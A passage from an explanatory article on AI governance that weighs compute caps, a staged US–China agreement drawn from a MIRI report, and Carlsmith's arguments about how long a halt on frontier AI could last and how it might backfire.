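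Without research limits, a project with less compute could eventually catch up with a paused leader. Using the estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, Carlsmith calculates that a project with a tenth of the leader's compute could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He expects research to slow during a pause, but AI systems that do research could speed it up again. His best guess is that a large coalition could prevent anyone from building world-ending AI "at least for a few years", and possibly a good deal longer, by controlling compute and tightening the limits over time.

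He doubts this would work for several decades. But he thinks the surveillance needed to rule out secret algorithm research would be much more frightening than monitoring chips. A halt that nobody expects to last for decades could do without that surveillance.

Whether a few years would be enough depends on what people do with them. Carlsmith would use the time for alignment research on real AI systems. AI would do much of this research, which could bring rapid progress if it worked. MIRI's preferred plan is to make people more intelligent first. Carlsmith thinks biological methods would probably take more than a decade, because researchers would have to develop them, the enhanced people would have to grow up or undergo treatment, and those people would then have to solve alignment. Someone who shares MIRI's pessimism about current alignment research therefore has much more reason to demand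 research limits.

### Starting with modest steps

A limited halt might also prepare the way for a stronger one. Appendix C of the MIRI report describes a hypothetical scenario in which this happens, though Scher and colleagues do not specifically recommend it.

In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders would make a joint declaration on responsible AI. They would promise, for example, not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. They would also start tracking chips and research, and developing ways to verify future limits. In the second stage, the two governments would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems and notify each other before very large training runs.

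Governments would negotiate the compute cap, research restrictions and chip monitoring only in the third stage, when they would also test methods for checking how chips are used. They would put the full agreement into force in the fourth stage. The last two stages would cover preparing for ASI and eventually building it safely.

With this sequence, officials would know where most of the chips were before they had to enforce a cap, and each government would have seen whether the other kept smaller promises. Voters would also have time to judge whether modest rules were enough. If a serious accident made leaders want a halt quickly, they would not have to design one from scratch.

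However, the first two stages would not stop anybody from training a larger model, and Scher and colleagues give no dates for any stage. At 3× a year, four years of declarations and reports would use up nearly all of a hundredfold safety margin. Governments might also treat the early steps as a substitute for a halt, particularly if companies could cite them as proof that somebody was already dealing with the problem. A staged plan is therefore most convincing if governments decide in advance what would trigger the next stage, such as a measured level of AI research automation.

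### How a partial halt could backfire

Some people fear that limits on hardware would push companies to put more effort into algorithms. In the online argument about data centres, one participant suggested that researchers might be relying on larger models because that is easier than inventing better methods. If governments took away that option, researchers might make the breakthroughs that the limits were meant to prevent.

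Another participant replied convincingly that researchers with plenty of chips may waste some on quick experiments, because these give results sooner even if they teach less per chip. With fewer chips they would choose experiments more carefully, so progress would slow by less than the cut in compute suggests. It would still slow, because they could already have chosen the careful approach if it were faster. The larger danger is that they would find methods that work well on small clusters, which are harder for inspectors to monitor.

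Governments might also compete in secret. Carlsmith worries that if countries cannot verify a ban on algorithm research, each will assume the others are continuing and do the same. They could then keep to an agreement on compute while still racing to improve algorithms. When the agreement ended, or one side broke it, both sides would have better methods ready to use on all the chips they had kept. A compute-only halt would do little to prevent this overhang.

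Still, countries that took the danger seriously might not want to cheat. Carlsmith gives an example in which the risk of human extinction is 50 percent if one country rushes ahead alone, but only 10 percent if both sides go slowly. A government that believed those numbers could prefer to wait as long as its rival waited, though it might still rush if its rival did. But it would need some confidence in its rival's beliefs as well as its behaviour, because one leader who thought the risk was negligible could restart the race.

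Governments could reduce the overhang by letting development continue in steps, with a safety review before each one. Carlsmith prefers this to a single pause followed by a return to unrestricted competition. Within one country, companies could show their methods to a regulator while keeping them secret from competitors, much as drug companies do. Reviews would be harder to arrange between the United States and China, because each government would expect the other's reviewers to pass on what they learned. Leaked secrets could help a hidden project catch up, so the reviews that made a halt more flexible might also shorten the time it could last.
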